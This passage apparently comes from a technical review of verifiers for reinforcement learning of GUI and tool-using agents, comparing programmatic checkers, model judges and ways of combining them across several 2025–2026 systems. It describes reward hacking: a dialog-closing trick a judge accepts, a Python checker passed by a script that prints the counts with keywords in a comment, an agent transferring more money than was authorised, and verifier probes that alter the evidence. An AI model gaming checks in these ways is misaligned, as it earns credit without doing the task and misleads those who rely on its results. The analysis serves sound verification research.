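The published totals don't show how often such errors coincided. The judge accepted six failures and the checker accepted eight, so the gate could accept between zero, if none overlapped, and six, which would give it the same false-positive rate as the judge alone. It could accept between 18 and 23 of the successes. Its *J* could therefore lie between 0.40 and 0.70, compared with 0.56 if the errors were independent.

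Whatever the overlap, the values of *J* obey a simple constraint:

*J*_gate + *J*_either = *J*_judge + *J*_checker

This holds because an attempt that both verifiers accept counts once under each rule, and an attempt that only one accepts counts once under "either". In the example, both sides equal 1.20, so the gate can beat the checker's 0.65 only if "either" falls below the judge's 0.55. Which rule works better depends on which attempts both verifiers accept. A gate works best when they accept the same successes but wrongly accept different failures.

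Giving verifiers different evidence can reduce the mistakes they share. Sun, Yu and colleagues replaced an ordinary pass of their verifier with one that could see screenshots and image files. Agreement with the reference labels rose, although the total number of passes stayed the same.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

The formula for *J* also assumes that a verifier is equally likely to accept any failed attempt. But some kinds of failure look much more convincing than others. If the verifier accepts one kind with probability *a*, failures of that kind have a positive average advantage when *a* is above the group's mean reward and a negative one when *a* is below it.

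Suppose a judge accepts the earlier trick of closing the dialog without exporting anything 90% of the time, but accepts only 70% of real exports. The judge's measured false-positive rate can still be low while the trick is rare, but it rises as training makes the trick more common. If the judge's errors were purely random, the rate wouldn't rise this way.

Training can also fail to discourage a mistake if the check misses it every time. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, found that the tests for a simulated payment task accepted a duplicate payment request in all three versions, so a reward based on them would never discourage the duplicate.

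A gate stops the dialog trick if the checker always detects the missing file. An equal-weight sum would still give the trick an average reward of 0.45. At the AndroidWorld rates, a real export would average 0.77 and an ordinary failure 0.17, so the agent would learn the trick in groups with no successes.

### Showing the judge what changed

Giving the program's findings to the judge removes the need for a fixed rule on what to do when the two disagree. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 generated environments such as shops and booking services. The agents call software tools instead of using a screen, so the results may not apply to GUI agents.

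Each environment stores its state in a database. For every task, a model writes a program that compares the database before and after the attempt and reports the changed records, the expected results and any warning signs. GPT-5 reads this report with the trajectory and marks the attempt as completed, partially completed, an agent error or an environment error. A completed attempt earns 1, a partially completed one earns 0.1, and the others earn 0. (A badly formatted tool call ends the attempt with a reward of −1.)

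The researchers argue that a program's verdict can't be final because the generated environments are unreliable. A model reviewed a sample of 100 environments and found at least one bug in 74% of them, and about 4% of attempts during training hit an environment error.

Two cases show how the judge uses the database report. In one, an agent asked a tool to create a routine. The database looked the same before and after, so a program that checked for a new record would have rejected the attempt. The judge concluded from the trajectory that the request had succeeded and accepted it. In the other, a tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. Every later call succeeded, so the trajectory looked fine, but the judge rejected the attempt because the database report showed that the intended event hadn't changed.

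No fixed rule would have handled both cases. A gate would have rejected the successful routine, and accepting either verdict would have passed the misplaced session. The judge can correct errors in both directions, so it can also overrule a program that is right.

Wang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with each kind of reward and tested them on three tool-use benchmarks. BFCLv3 covers function calls, τ²-bench covers customer-service conversations, and MCP-Universe covers tasks that use real online tools.

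| Model | Reward used in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None (untrained) | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.1 |
| | Judge only | 51.9 | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| | Program only | 55.7 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| | Judge with database report | **64.5** | **22.6** | 6.7 |
| 8B | None (untrained) | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| | Judge only | 55.5 | 26.4 | 10.6 |
| | Program only | 60.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| | Judge with database report | **65.9** | **33.5** | **11.2** |
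| 14B | None (untrained) | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
| | Judge only | 65.4 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| | Program only | 65.0 | 29.5 | 8.4 |
| | Judge with database report | **70.2** | **39.0** | **12.3** |

The judge with the database report scored highest everywhere except for one tie. Its lead is large on BFCLv3 and τ²-bench. On MCP-Universe, the scores correspond to 179 tasks, so it beat the judge alone by one task with the 8B model and three with the 14B model.

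Neither verifier was consistently better on its own. The researchers say the program alone did better than the judge alone, but for the 14B model the judge did better on all three benchmarks. Training on either verdict alone also left that model worse at τ²-bench than it was before training.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the database report, because the program-only reward had no partial credit. Under GRPO, if one attempt in a group of 16 earns 0.1 for partial completion and the rest earn 0, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as if it had earned 1 for success. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning on tasks that no attempt completed.

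The researchers also did not report how often the combined verdicts were correct. Instead, they had three models judge each of 100 trajectories five times. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all five times on 90.8% of the trajectories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.0% and Qwen3.5 on 76.3%. These results show only that the models' verdicts contain limited random noise, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

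Using GPT-5 as the judge added about $1.80 to the cost of a training step of up to 1,024 attempts, or less than 0.2 cents per verdict. ProRe's verdicts cost far more, but ProRe has to operate a phone to find its evidence, whereas Agent World Model's programs read a database directly.

### Letting a program overrule the judge

Some requirements are too important to leave to a judge alone. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) grades agents on 50 simulated banking tasks, using programs that inspect actions and records and a model that judges a list of criteria. In the 25 tasks without a conversation, some of the program checks are tied to a criterion, which passes only if the check passes and the judge also passes it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that pass.

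In the other 25 tasks, the agent works with a simulated bank employee, and the reward is the average of the share of checks passed and the weighted share of criteria passed. In both settings, failing a mandatory requirement reduces the whole reward to zero.

For example, one agent saw that approval for a revised payment was still pending but transferred $51,800 when only $43,650 was authorised. A weighted sum could have given it credit for the rest of its work. With the gate, it earned nothing, as did all 41 attempts that broke the approval rules in an audit of nine tasks.

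These gates leave little partial credit. Of 1,600 attempts by four models, 812 earned 0, 658 earned 1 and only 130 earned a score in between. On one task, all 32 attempts earned 0. Rupawalla evaluated the models without training them, but GRPO training would get no signal from such a task until an attempt got past the gate.

*VibePrevisBench* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) uses both a gate and an average to grade 3D animations that agents create by writing code for Blender, a graphics program. The code must run, render the whole video and produce a scene that Blender can reopen, or the attempt scores 0. A program then compares the scene with hidden facts about objects, movements and cameras. A judge watches the video and rates only the items that passed the program's checks, and the final score averages the two results.

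The program and the judge catch different errors here. One task asked for riders filmed at eye level, but the agent placed the camera high above them. The judge gave the video 95.5 out of 100, while the program detected the wrong camera position. In another video, a car passed the program's checks because it was in the frame and turned correctly, but it was so far away that the judge could hardly recognise it.

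However, the judge scores only items that have already passed the program's check. An agent can therefore get many facts wrong and still score well with the judge if the remaining items are easy to see. The average then gives the agent more credit than a gate on the whole scene would.

### Asking the judge a narrower question

A judge may also be more reliable if a program handles everything that needs an exact match. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for agents that call tools on a simulated phone with apps for email, messages and calendars. Human annotators specify the smallest set of state-changing actions that completes each task. The agent can look up any amount of information, but its state-changing actions must match this set.

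The verifier first checks that the agent used the right tools the right number of times. It then tries to match each annotated action to one of the agent's:

1. An exact check compares values such as the ID of the email that the agent answered.
2. A soft check asks a language model whether flexible content, such as the text of the reply, is equivalent.
3. Further rules check that actions happened in a valid order and, where the task sets a time, within 5 seconds before or 25 seconds after it.

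An attempt succeeds only if every annotated action has a match. For example, a reply fails if it answers the wrong email or has the wrong content.

Froger and colleagues compared this verifier with a judge that received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B on 450 trajectories labelled by hand:

| Verifier | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
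| Judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Exact and soft checks | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The figures imply that the judge alone accepted about a third of the failures, while the combined verifier accepted fewer than 1%. Recall also rose, which a gate on the judge's original verdicts couldn't have achieved. This is probably because the model makes fewer mistakes when it only has to compare two messages and doesn't also have to track IDs, order and timing.

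The results also depend on the prompts, which the researchers had adjusted for Llama. Recall fell to 0.89 when Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 replaced it. Training agents with the verifier also exposed a weakness in the soft check, which Froger and colleagues then fixed.

The exact checks work only if a task has essentially one correct set of changes. If the annotated solution uses the Chats app, an agent that sends the same text through Messages fails. Tasks have to be specific enough to rule out such alternatives, which is harder for ordinary desktop requests.

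### A weighted reward for a GUI agent

*UI-Mem* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the only system compared here that trains an agent that works through a screen, and it adds scores together instead of using a gate. It trains phone agents using a memory of plans and mistakes from earlier attempts. Only some attempts in each group receive advice from this memory.

To judge an attempt, a vision-language model compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes the changes. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, reads these descriptions and decides which important states the agent reached. If the task is to rename a file, for example, these states are selecting the file, opening the rename dialog and renaming the file. DeepSeek-V3 also decides whether the agent completed the task, and it may mark the task complete even if the descriptions omit an intermediate state.

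The researchers call this rule-based verification, but no program reads the phone's state. The text can't reveal anything missing from the screenshots, though it did help the models interpret what was there. Accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 72.4% when the same vision-language model judged the screenshots directly. Because the text-based method also adds a second model, the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using text.

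The reward has three parts:

*R* = λₒ*r*_outcome + λₚ*r*_progress + α*u* *r*_outcome

Here *r*_outcome is 1 for a completed task, *r*_progress is the share of intermediate steps completed, and *u* is 1 if the agent had no advice from the memory. The last term adds reward for succeeding without help. The weights λₒ, λₚ and α set the importance of each term.

The progress score lets the agent learn from groups in which every attempt fails. Xiao and colleagues use groups of four, so if one failed attempt gets further than the other three, and those three score the same, it receives an advantage of +1.73. In their tests on AndroidWorld, ordinary GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 47.6% to 53.0%, and adding the progress score raised it to 57.3%.

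The outcome and progress scores both depend on the vision-language model's descriptions. If the model describes a tap on "Save" that never happened, both scores can be wrong, so adding them protects against errors much less than an independent check would. The progress score can also reward work that is useless to the user. One agent had to create a contact called Chen Yu at the company Xiaomi. It entered the company, left out the name, saved the contact and earned 0.6.

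## Using a judge only where a program cannot see the result

Averages and gates need verdicts from both the program and the judge on the same attempt. It takes less computation to have the program check everything it can read reliably and use a judge only for the rest. The verifier's designer must then decide which results a program can read, and whether the judge's verdicts should count as a reward in training at all.

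### Turning results into files

OS-Helix is a desktop agent that can click, type, and run Python and shell commands. In *OS-Helix*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built its training tasks across 45 applications on the principle that "everything is a file". The verifier should, if possible, find a task's result in a file or in the output of a command. Some results, such as a saved spreadsheet, are already files. Others can be turned into files by saving a copy of a web page, exporting something an application holds only in memory, or having the agent write its answer to a text file.

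Programmatic state checks suit an agent that can use both menus and scripts. For example, a checker that reads the saved spreadsheet returns the same result whichever way the agent edited it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the desktop and proposes the instruction and the conditions for success. A second, independent run of the same model then writes the verifier and can't change either of them. It chooses between three kinds:

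- If a file or command output captures the condition, it writes a checker.
- If the evidence is visual and no reliable program can recover it, it uses a vision-language judge. The judge receives the trajectory and a description of the objects, attributes and positions to look for.
- If each adds evidence that the other lacks, it uses both.

Many tasks that seem visual need no judge. In one, the agent sets the recording program OBS Studio to 1280×720 at 30 frames per second, creates a matching project in the video editor Shotcut, and writes the two settings into a text file. A person would do this through menus and dialogs, but OBS saves its settings in a profile file and Shotcut saves the video format in its project file, so three short programs can check the whole task. The score is the average of the three checks.

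### What a file leaves out

Converting a result to a file can lose the part that matters. According to Yang and colleagues, document structure, metadata and application settings usually survive, but rendered layout, canvas appearance and temporary interface states may not. For instance, a slide file stores the text, the font and the size of the text box, but whether the text overflows the box depends on the program that draws the slide and the fonts installed on the machine.

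Exporting the slide as an image would preserve the overflow, but the checker would then have only pixels and no simple rule for recognising the problem. A programmatic check may therefore fail because the file lacks the information, or because the information is in a form that simple rules can't interpret. More access to the machine helps only in the first case.

In one of OS-Helix's failures, the agent had to transfer a table from a spreadsheet to a text document and preserve its formatting. It converted the table in code, which lost the alternating row shading. When it looked at the result on screen, it noticed a difference but attributed it to missing currency symbols, so it added dollar signs and left the rows unshaded. A checker that compared only the cell text would have missed the lost shading.

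The judge in OS-Helix can also miss results, because its evidence is the trajectory. If the agent edits a photo with a Python script and never opens the edited photo, no screenshot shows the result, so the judge would need the file itself.

### Keeping the judge's share small

XLANG's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) divides the work in the same way for evaluation. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints each. Programs score most of the checkpoints. A model judges matters such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements or whether an email suits its context, by answering a checklist of yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall grade.

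The researchers test each judge prompt before accepting it. Using every judge model the benchmark supports, they run the prompt on final states they have labelled as correct and on wrong ones that are easy to confuse with them. If the task were to decline an invitation politely, one such wrong state might be a polite email that accepts it. They keep the prompt only if the verdicts are consistently accurate. These wrong states are much like the hard negatives in *UI-Mate*, but they test a judge instead of a checker.

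Model judgement contributes 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task. If all tasks carry equal weight, judge errors can shift the average partial score by at most 11.53 points. However, the same limits imply that at least 25 of the 108 tasks depend partly on a judge. The benchmark's main measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes fully. If full completion requires passing every checkpoint, one wrong judgement can turn a completed task into a failure, however few points that checkpoint carries.

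The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is also one of the agents the benchmark ranks. A model could grade its own work leniently, although a yes-or-no checklist leaves less room for this than an overall grade would.

The researchers also look for errors in the programs. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the program checks only the waypoints, an agent could earn credit for a driving route. A rigid check, by contrast, may penalise harmless differences in formatting. If the range of correct answers is limited, the researchers loosen the check or have a model judge the result. Otherwise they tighten the instruction or drop the task. Two people also test every task by completing it from start to finish, which is feasible for 108 tasks but hardly for the tens of thousands in a training set.

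### How three industrial agents divide the work

Training reports from ByteDance and Alibaba draw the line in different places. For ByteDance's agent, the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes three sources of reward:

- In browser games, a script reads variables such as the score or the level from the running game.
- For questions that the agent answers by browsing, a reference answer exists, and a language model decides whether the agent's answer matches it.
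- For open-ended tasks on 690 websites, there is neither a checker nor a reference answer, so UI-TARS-2 itself acts as the judge. It reads the full text history and the last five screenshots and returns a score.

The browsing judge has a much easier task than the website judge because it only has to compare two answers. To prepare UI-TARS-2 to judge websites, the researchers trained it on annotated examples and then with a separate round of reinforcement learning. Since the agent and its judge are versions of the same model, they may misread an instruction in the same way. The judge also can't see anything that appeared only before the last five screenshots, unless the agent wrote it down.

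Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, divide the tasks for Alibaba's phone agent by how much work it would take to write a checker. For tasks with clear criteria, programs with full access to the emulated phone inspect the phone's state. For complex tasks whose rules would take too long to write, a judge evaluates the trajectory. Someone might well be able to write a program that reads the results of some of these complex tasks. Both kinds of verdict serve as rewards.

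The combined system agreed with human annotations 83% of the time, but the judge alone could be much less accurate. If programs produced half of the verdicts and were right 95% of the time, the judge would be right only 71% of the time.

MAI-UI's training method can also reinforce a judge's mistake several times. Zhou and colleagues keep up to eight recent successful attempts at each task and add some of them to any group in which every new attempt fails, so an attempt that the judge wrongly accepted may be reused.

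The same team later built Qwen-UI-Agent, where only programs provide the outcome reward. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes about 10,000 tasks with generated checkers, which inspect the final state and return 1 or 0. While building the tasks, the researchers have several models attempt them and use a judge to see whether the checkers' results fit what happened, but the judge doesn't score the agent during this training.

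The judge mainly selects demonstrations, which are recorded attempts that a model learns to imitate before reinforcement learning begins. From each attempt, successful or not, the judge extracts stretches of correct steps, the first step at which the agent reconsiders its approach, and the steps that recover from a mistake. Training on these pieces worked at least as well as training on whole attempts that checkers had accepted. A checker that reads only the final state couldn't make this selection, because the final state doesn't show which steps of a failed attempt were correct.

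On physical phones, a judge also separates the agent's failures from those caused by the device, the app or the network. Without this step, a dropped connection would look like a bad decision by the agent.

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* justifies the division between checkers and judges on the grounds that checkers give precise verdicts but take a long time to write and validate, even with strong models, while judges improve as models do. This is a good reason to use judges where the volume of data is large, but it isn't evidence that judges would fail as a source of rewards, and the report doesn't present it as such.

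### The argument for leaving judges out of the reward

Yang and colleagues also keep judges out of reinforcement learning, which uses only tasks that checkers can score alone, but they use visual judgement to help select demonstrations. They argue that judges are brittle, need too much computation, and give scores that don't mean the same as a checker's. They describe excluding judges from reinforcement learning as typical engineering practice, but UI-TARS-2 and MAI-UI show that practice is more divided.

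Brittleness is the most important of these. Judges can miss small discrepancies, such as a lost border or a slightly wrong colour. But that alone doesn't explain why a judge may select demonstrations but not give rewards. The argument also depends on a step the researchers leave implicit, which is that the same error affects the two kinds of training differently. OS-Helix's demonstrations come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the process doesn't change that model. A demonstration the judge wrongly accepts is one bad example among thousands. In reinforcement learning, the agent changes in response to the verdicts, so a mistake the judge regularly accepts becomes more common.

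In MAI-UI, the model attempts tasks, a judge selects the good attempts, and the model trains on them. Repeating this over several rounds favours whatever the judge accepts. In OS-Helix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the visual results of its own demonstrations, so it may approve its own mistakes.

Checkers are also brittle. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they often depend on particular application versions or export formats, and that nearly correct work can score zero. One of their published checkers also appears easy to exploit. The task is to write a Python script that counts the cars in a spreadsheet by fuel-efficiency category. The checker searches the script's text for certain words, such as the name of a spreadsheet library, and runs the script to compare the counts. A script that just prints the right counts, with the expected words in a comment, would pass both checks.

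Checkers also make mistakes, but they can still be preferable to judges because their mistakes are easier to find and repair. People can read a checker's code and rerun it on a saved state to get the same result, whereas a judge's mistake may depend on details of the screenshot that nobody has noticed.

The premise that a judge costs too much is weaker. OS-Helix's reinforcement learning ran for 1,000 steps with 64 attempts in each batch, or at most about 64,000 attempts. Dai and colleagues report that judges that only read trajectories cost 1.0 to 1.7 cents per verdict, so judging every attempt would cost roughly $640 to $1,100. Long desktop trajectories could cost more to judge, and a judge that probes the machine certainly would cost more. But the run already used 32 H200 processors, so a simple judge should have been affordable.

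The last premise is that the two scores mean different things. A checker adds up explicitly weighted items, while a judge gives a general impression. Averaging their scores would make an attempt with 1.0 from the checker and 0.6 from the judge look as good as one with 0.8 from both. Yang and colleagues therefore require at least 0.8 from each when selecting demonstrations, which would exclude the attempt the judge scored 0.6.

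This objection to averaging is sound, but it doesn't rule out other uses of a judge. A gate or a yes-or-no checklist avoids the problem. The objection also doesn't apply to tasks that a judge scores alone, because GRPO compares attempts only with others at the same task and rescales their rewards. A threshold on the checker's score doesn't guarantee a correct demonstration either. In the OBS task, a text file with the right resolution but the wrong frame rate gets half marks, so the average is 0.83 and the attempt passes.

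Of the three premises, only the one about repeatable errors gives a strong reason to treat rewards differently from demonstrations. How much it matters depends on the judge and the task.

### What exclusion costs, and a reply

Yang and colleagues concede that excluding judges limits the variety of tasks available for training. Drawing, page layout and photo editing tasks would probably be excluded. The agent can still imitate demonstrations of such tasks, but it gets no feedback on its own attempts.

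The bias can also affect tasks that stay in the training set. If a checker for the table transfer reads only the text, an attempt earns the same reward whether or not it preserves the shading. Since converting the table in code may take fewer steps, the agent has no incentive to use the slower method that keeps the formatting.

ByteDance's experience is the main evidence against the exclusion argument. The researchers tested UI-TARS-2 as a judge on 300 human-labelled attempts, where it scored an F1 of 83.8 out of 100 with a relatively high false-positive rate. They still used it to give rewards. Both the rewards and scores on separate benchmarks rose during training, and manual inspection found no substantial reward hacking (behaviour that earns reward without doing the task). The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* suggests that this is because success in agent tasks is more concrete than quality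 in general writing.

Judges with quite different precision and recall can have an F1 of 83.8. For example, a judge with 75% precision and 95% recall would have this score, and one in four of the attempts it accepted would be failures. The researchers think training still worked because a failed attempt contains many correct steps, and the benefit of rewarding those outweighs the harm of rewarding the wrong ones.

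That explanation is incomplete, because a judge that accepted every attempt would reward even more correct steps, yet its verdicts would not show which attempts had succeeded. Training needs a judge that accepts successes more often than failures and, ideally, does not accept any one kind of failure especially often. UI-TARS-2 may have met this condition on ordinary websites, where a confirmation page often shows whether the task succeeded.

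The benchmark gains are better evidence than the manual inspection, because the agent couldn't raise those scores by merely satisfying its own judge. But they don't isolate the judge's contribution, because ByteDance trained separate versions of the agent on games, browsing and website tasks, then merged them by averaging their parameters. ByteDance also couldn't compare the judge with a checker on the website tasks, because no checker existed for them. The result shows that an imperfect judge need not ruin training, which refutes a blanket rule against judges, but it provides little evidence about subtle visual tasks.

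### An image edit that must look right

Suppose the instruction is to brighten a dark photo until the faces are clearly visible, keep the detail in the sky, and export the result as bright.png. A checker can confirm that the file exists, has the right dimensions, still shows the same photo, and is brighter than the original, but it has no simple rule for deciding whether the faces are clear and the sky looks natural.

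The agent makes eight attempts. Three are good, and five turn the sky into a white patch. All eight pass the checker. The table shows what GRPO would do with four different rewards, where the judge's verdict counts only if the checker accepts the file:

| Reward | Good edits accepted | Washed-out edits accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 | – |
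| Checker and a fairly good judge | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Checker and a judge that ignores the sky | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 | – |
| Checker and a judge that prefers bright images | 1 of 3 | 5 of 5 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

With the checker alone, the agent learns nothing from this group. In a group where some attempts fail to brighten the photo, it would learn to make the photo brighter, whatever happens to the sky. Leaving out the judge therefore still gives this task a bad reward, and the trainer has to drop the task or accept brightness as a poor substitute for what the user wanted.

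The fairly good judge makes one mistake in eight, but training still discourages four of the five washed-out edits and reinforces all the good ones. ByteDance's reply describes this kind of case. The judge that prefers bright images does harm, because training pushes the agent away from two of the three good edits. The exclusion argument is about this kind of harm, which the checker can't prevent because every washed-out file passes.

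Testing the judge as in *OSWorld 2.0* would help tell these cases apart before training. The researchers could show it a good edit, a washed-out one, the unedited photo and one with clear faces but distorted colours. A judge that fails this test shouldn't give rewards. Even a judge that passes may accept an odd kind of edit that wasn't in the test and appears only during training, so people would need to keep checking samples of the accepted images.

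Some of the judge's work could also move to the checker. A limit on the share of pure white pixels would catch most washed-out skies. But it would also reject some good edits of snow scenes, so the limit would have to vary with the photo.

OS-Helix's compromise works fairly well here. Suppose a teacher model made the same eight edits and the fairly good judge selected four as demonstrations. Three of those four (75%) would be good, compared with three of all eight (37.5%) without selection. Training wouldn't make the remaining bad example more common, because the teacher doesn't change. But the agent would only learn to imitate the teacher's edits. To improve on them through its own attempts, it would need a reward that depends on how the photo looks.

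## Errors that remain, and errors in the labels that count them

Every way of combining programs and judges still produces some wrong verdicts. A verifier may check the wrong condition, fail to reach the state it needs, change that state while inspecting it, or apply a rule that is too strict. These errors are hard to count because the reference labels usually come from handwritten scripts, which also contain errors.

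### Checking the wrong condition

Shi and colleagues describe six cases in which IRA, running on GPT-5.5, disagreed with the benchmark's script:

| Instruction | IRA's verdict and reason | Script's verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make Chrome warn about unsafe websites | Success: Standard protection is on | Failure: Enhanced protection is off |
| Mirror a figure horizontally in GIMP | Success: the undo history shows the flip | Failure: no saved image shows the flip |
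| Put VLC in fullscreen mode | Failure: playback controls are visible | Success: the window fills the screen |
| Set the terminal to the Solarized Dark theme permanently | Failure: the colours aren't exactly Solarized Dark | Success: the theme is dark |
| Bold the text on slide 1, and enlarge and underline the title | Failure: a second text box isn't bold | Success: the file matches the reference |
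| Insert an image in the top-left corner of slide 2 | Failure: its vertical position is −1 cm | Success: the position is close enough |

The clearest mistake is the VLC case. Playback controls can appear on top of a fullscreen video, but IRA took them as proof that the video was in a window. The script compares the size of VLC's window with the size of the screen, and IRA could have queried both but didn't. Its prompt may have contributed to the mistake, because it includes an instruction to rely on screenshots for anything visible and use the other tools for hidden state.

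In the GIMP case, IRA missed an unstated requirement. It accepted the attempt on the grounds that the instruction did not include saving the image, even though a save dialog was still open. Most people who ask for an edited image expect the edit to be saved. But IRA's prompt forbids conditions beyond the instruction, a sensible protection against false negatives, so the model has to judge which unstated expectations are part of the request.

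Shi and colleagues attribute all six disagreements to IRA, but some may be errors in the script. The user asked for Solarized Dark by name, so IRA followed the instruction more closely than a script that accepts any dark theme. "Bold the text on slide 1" could also reasonably include every text box. In the Chrome case, the instruction doesn't specify a level of protection, and the standard level might satisfy a user who wanted warnings.

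More probing would have settled the VLC case but not the others, where IRA already had the relevant facts. A generated checker can contain the same kind of misreading and apply it to every attempt. The six cases don't show how common each kind of error is, because Shi and colleagues don't break down IRA's 42 errors on the full benchmark by cause.

### State that a verifier can't reach

A verifier with the right conditions may still be unable to check them. Google's VeriCUA ran its AndroidWorld tests on an emulated Pixel 6 with root access, which lets a program read every app's private files, so the verifier could read everything that AndroidWorld's own checkers can. On an ordinary phone, Android stops programs from reading other apps' private data, and few owners have root access. The verifier would be unable to read most of the databases it relies on.

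On phones, VAGEN probes only through the screen, which is closer to what an ordinary phone allows. When Cui and colleagues tested it on AndroidWorld, it agreed with the benchmark's scripts on 93.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts, compared with 91.4% for ProRe and 87.9% for the best judge that only read trajectories. Across the 116 tasks, it agreed with the scripts on two more attempts than ProRe and six more than the trajectory judge.

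So the screen can be enough when apps show their data in menus and lists. But AndroidWorld's apps need no login and keep their data on the device. These results don't show how well VAGEN would work with a banking app that requires a fingerprint, or with a setting that no menu displays.

Live websites pose the same problem, since the verifier can check only the pages that the agent's account can open. Sun, Yu and colleagues studied a related limit using recorded attempts on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Their verifier had no access to the sites, so when a recording was inconclusive, it used a single model's initial judgment.

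| Evidence in the recording | Attempts settled by the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 33% | 80.0% |
| Screenshots and accessibility trees | 75% | 80.0% |
| Accessibility trees | 85% | 76.7% |

Accessibility trees can include parts of a page that a screenshot cuts off. In one attempt, the last screenshot showed cheap shoes, but the tree showed that the agent had opened a keyword search instead of the right category and that some prices were above the limit. Across all the attempts, though, the trees let the verifier decide many more cases without making it more accurate, and even the complete text of a page may not show what the server has stored.

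Sun, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that access to the machine solves this problem only for software that researchers can instrument. Researchers can train agents on emulators and copies of websites, but an agent that works on live accounts will also encounter software whose state no verifier could read during training.

### Probes that change the machine

A judge can alter the evidence while looking for it. One GUI-RewardBench task was to copy a price from a photographed receipt into a document. To read the receipt, IRA double-clicked twice in the wrong place and pressed Enter without opening the image. It then pressed Escape to leave a text field it had selected by accident, and later opened the image with a command. Nothing went wrong here, but a stray Enter could confirm a dialog. In the GIMP case, IRA tried to dismiss the open save dialog, which was part of the state it was judging.

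GUI-RewardBench gives a rough idea of how much the state can shift. Its scripts run only after the verifier has finished, and they counted a different number of successes for each version of IRA:

| Verifier | Successes | Failures | GUI actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four screenshot judges | 171 | 150 | 0 |
| IRA with GPT-5.4 | 164 | 157 | 0.3 |
| IRA with Qwen3.6 | 157 | 164 | 3.7 |
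| IRA with GPT-5.5 | 152 | 169 | 0.1 |

All three IRA runs ended with fewer successes than the screenshot runs, which is consistent with probes sometimes spoiling a correct result. Qwen3.6 made about 25 times as many GUI actions as GPT-5.5 but lost fewer successes, which suggests clicks weren't the main cause. Differences between replays probably explain part of the change, and shell commands can also alter a machine. Replaying the attempts several times without any verifier would separate these effects.

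The order of the steps also affects how the benchmark counts a damaging probe. Suppose the agent saved a file correctly, IRA accidentally deleted it, and IRA then reported that the file was missing. The script would then find no file either, so IRA's verdict would count as correct even though it had rejected a successful attempt. Wang and colleagues, whose VeriCUA has a trained Judge, avoid this in training by recording the script's verdict before the Probe interacts with the machine.

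Sun, Yu and colleagues save their AndroidWorld snapshots after the benchmark's script has run, so probes can't affect the labels. Restoring a snapshot also prevents damage caused by one verification from carrying over to the next, although the damage can still affect that verification's own verdict.

Google's VeriCUA also restricts what the verifier can do. The model can read the machine in only 17 approved ways, such as listing a folder or querying a database, and the software rejects arguments that could inject another command. VeriCUA reads the clipboard last because doing so disturbs the screen. It also takes a digest (a short fingerprint) of the stored data it plans to read, and compares the digests from before and after the checks. This can reveal an accidental change to that data, but not to other files or to an unsaved document.

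VAGEN uses a looser restriction when it verifies an attempt several times and takes a majority vote. To avoid slow snapshots, Cui and colleagues run the votes one after another on the same machine. The prompt forbids actions that would change the evidence, and a second language model helps enforce this. Accuracy was only slightly lower without the restriction, which suggests that VAGEN seldom damages important evidence. But the second model may miss a harmful click if the verifier doesn't predict that it will change anything. VAGEN's main results come from single verifications without this restriction.

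A strict read-only rule also excludes some useful checks. The most direct way to test whether a VLC setting survives a restart is to restart VLC, which changes the state of the machine. A verifier could do this if it could restore the machine from a snapshot afterwards. Otherwise, it has to look for the setting in a file, which doesn't confirm that VLC will use it.

### Rules that are too strict

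A checker can avoid damaging the machine and still give zero to good or nearly correct work. The tests that Yang and colleagues describe for OS-Helix's checkers require the code to compile and to give the starting state a score of zero. They wouldn't reveal this problem, because a checker that rejects every result would pass both. *UI-Mate*'s test on a finished reference state would catch that extreme case.

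Whether zero is the wrong score depends on the fault. If one cell in a spreadsheet is wrong, the attempt has failed, and a score of zero merely withholds partial credit. It is a real false negative if the work is correct but takes a form that the checker's author didn't expect. Cui and colleagues found several examples in OSWorld-Verified:

- An agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands instead of the settings menu, and the script rejected the result.
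- An agent had to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. The script accepted "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg", but the agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg".
- An agent had to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B. It used column D, while the script checked only column C.

The first two look like clear mistakes by the scripts. The third is more debatable, since most people would expect the new column next to the others. Accepting more filenames would fix the second case, but only for names someone thinks of in advance.

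### Measuring a verifier against a script

These scripts also supply the reference labels for many tests of judges and hybrid verifiers, so when a judge correctly accepts "Mount Huashan.jpg", the test counts a false positive.

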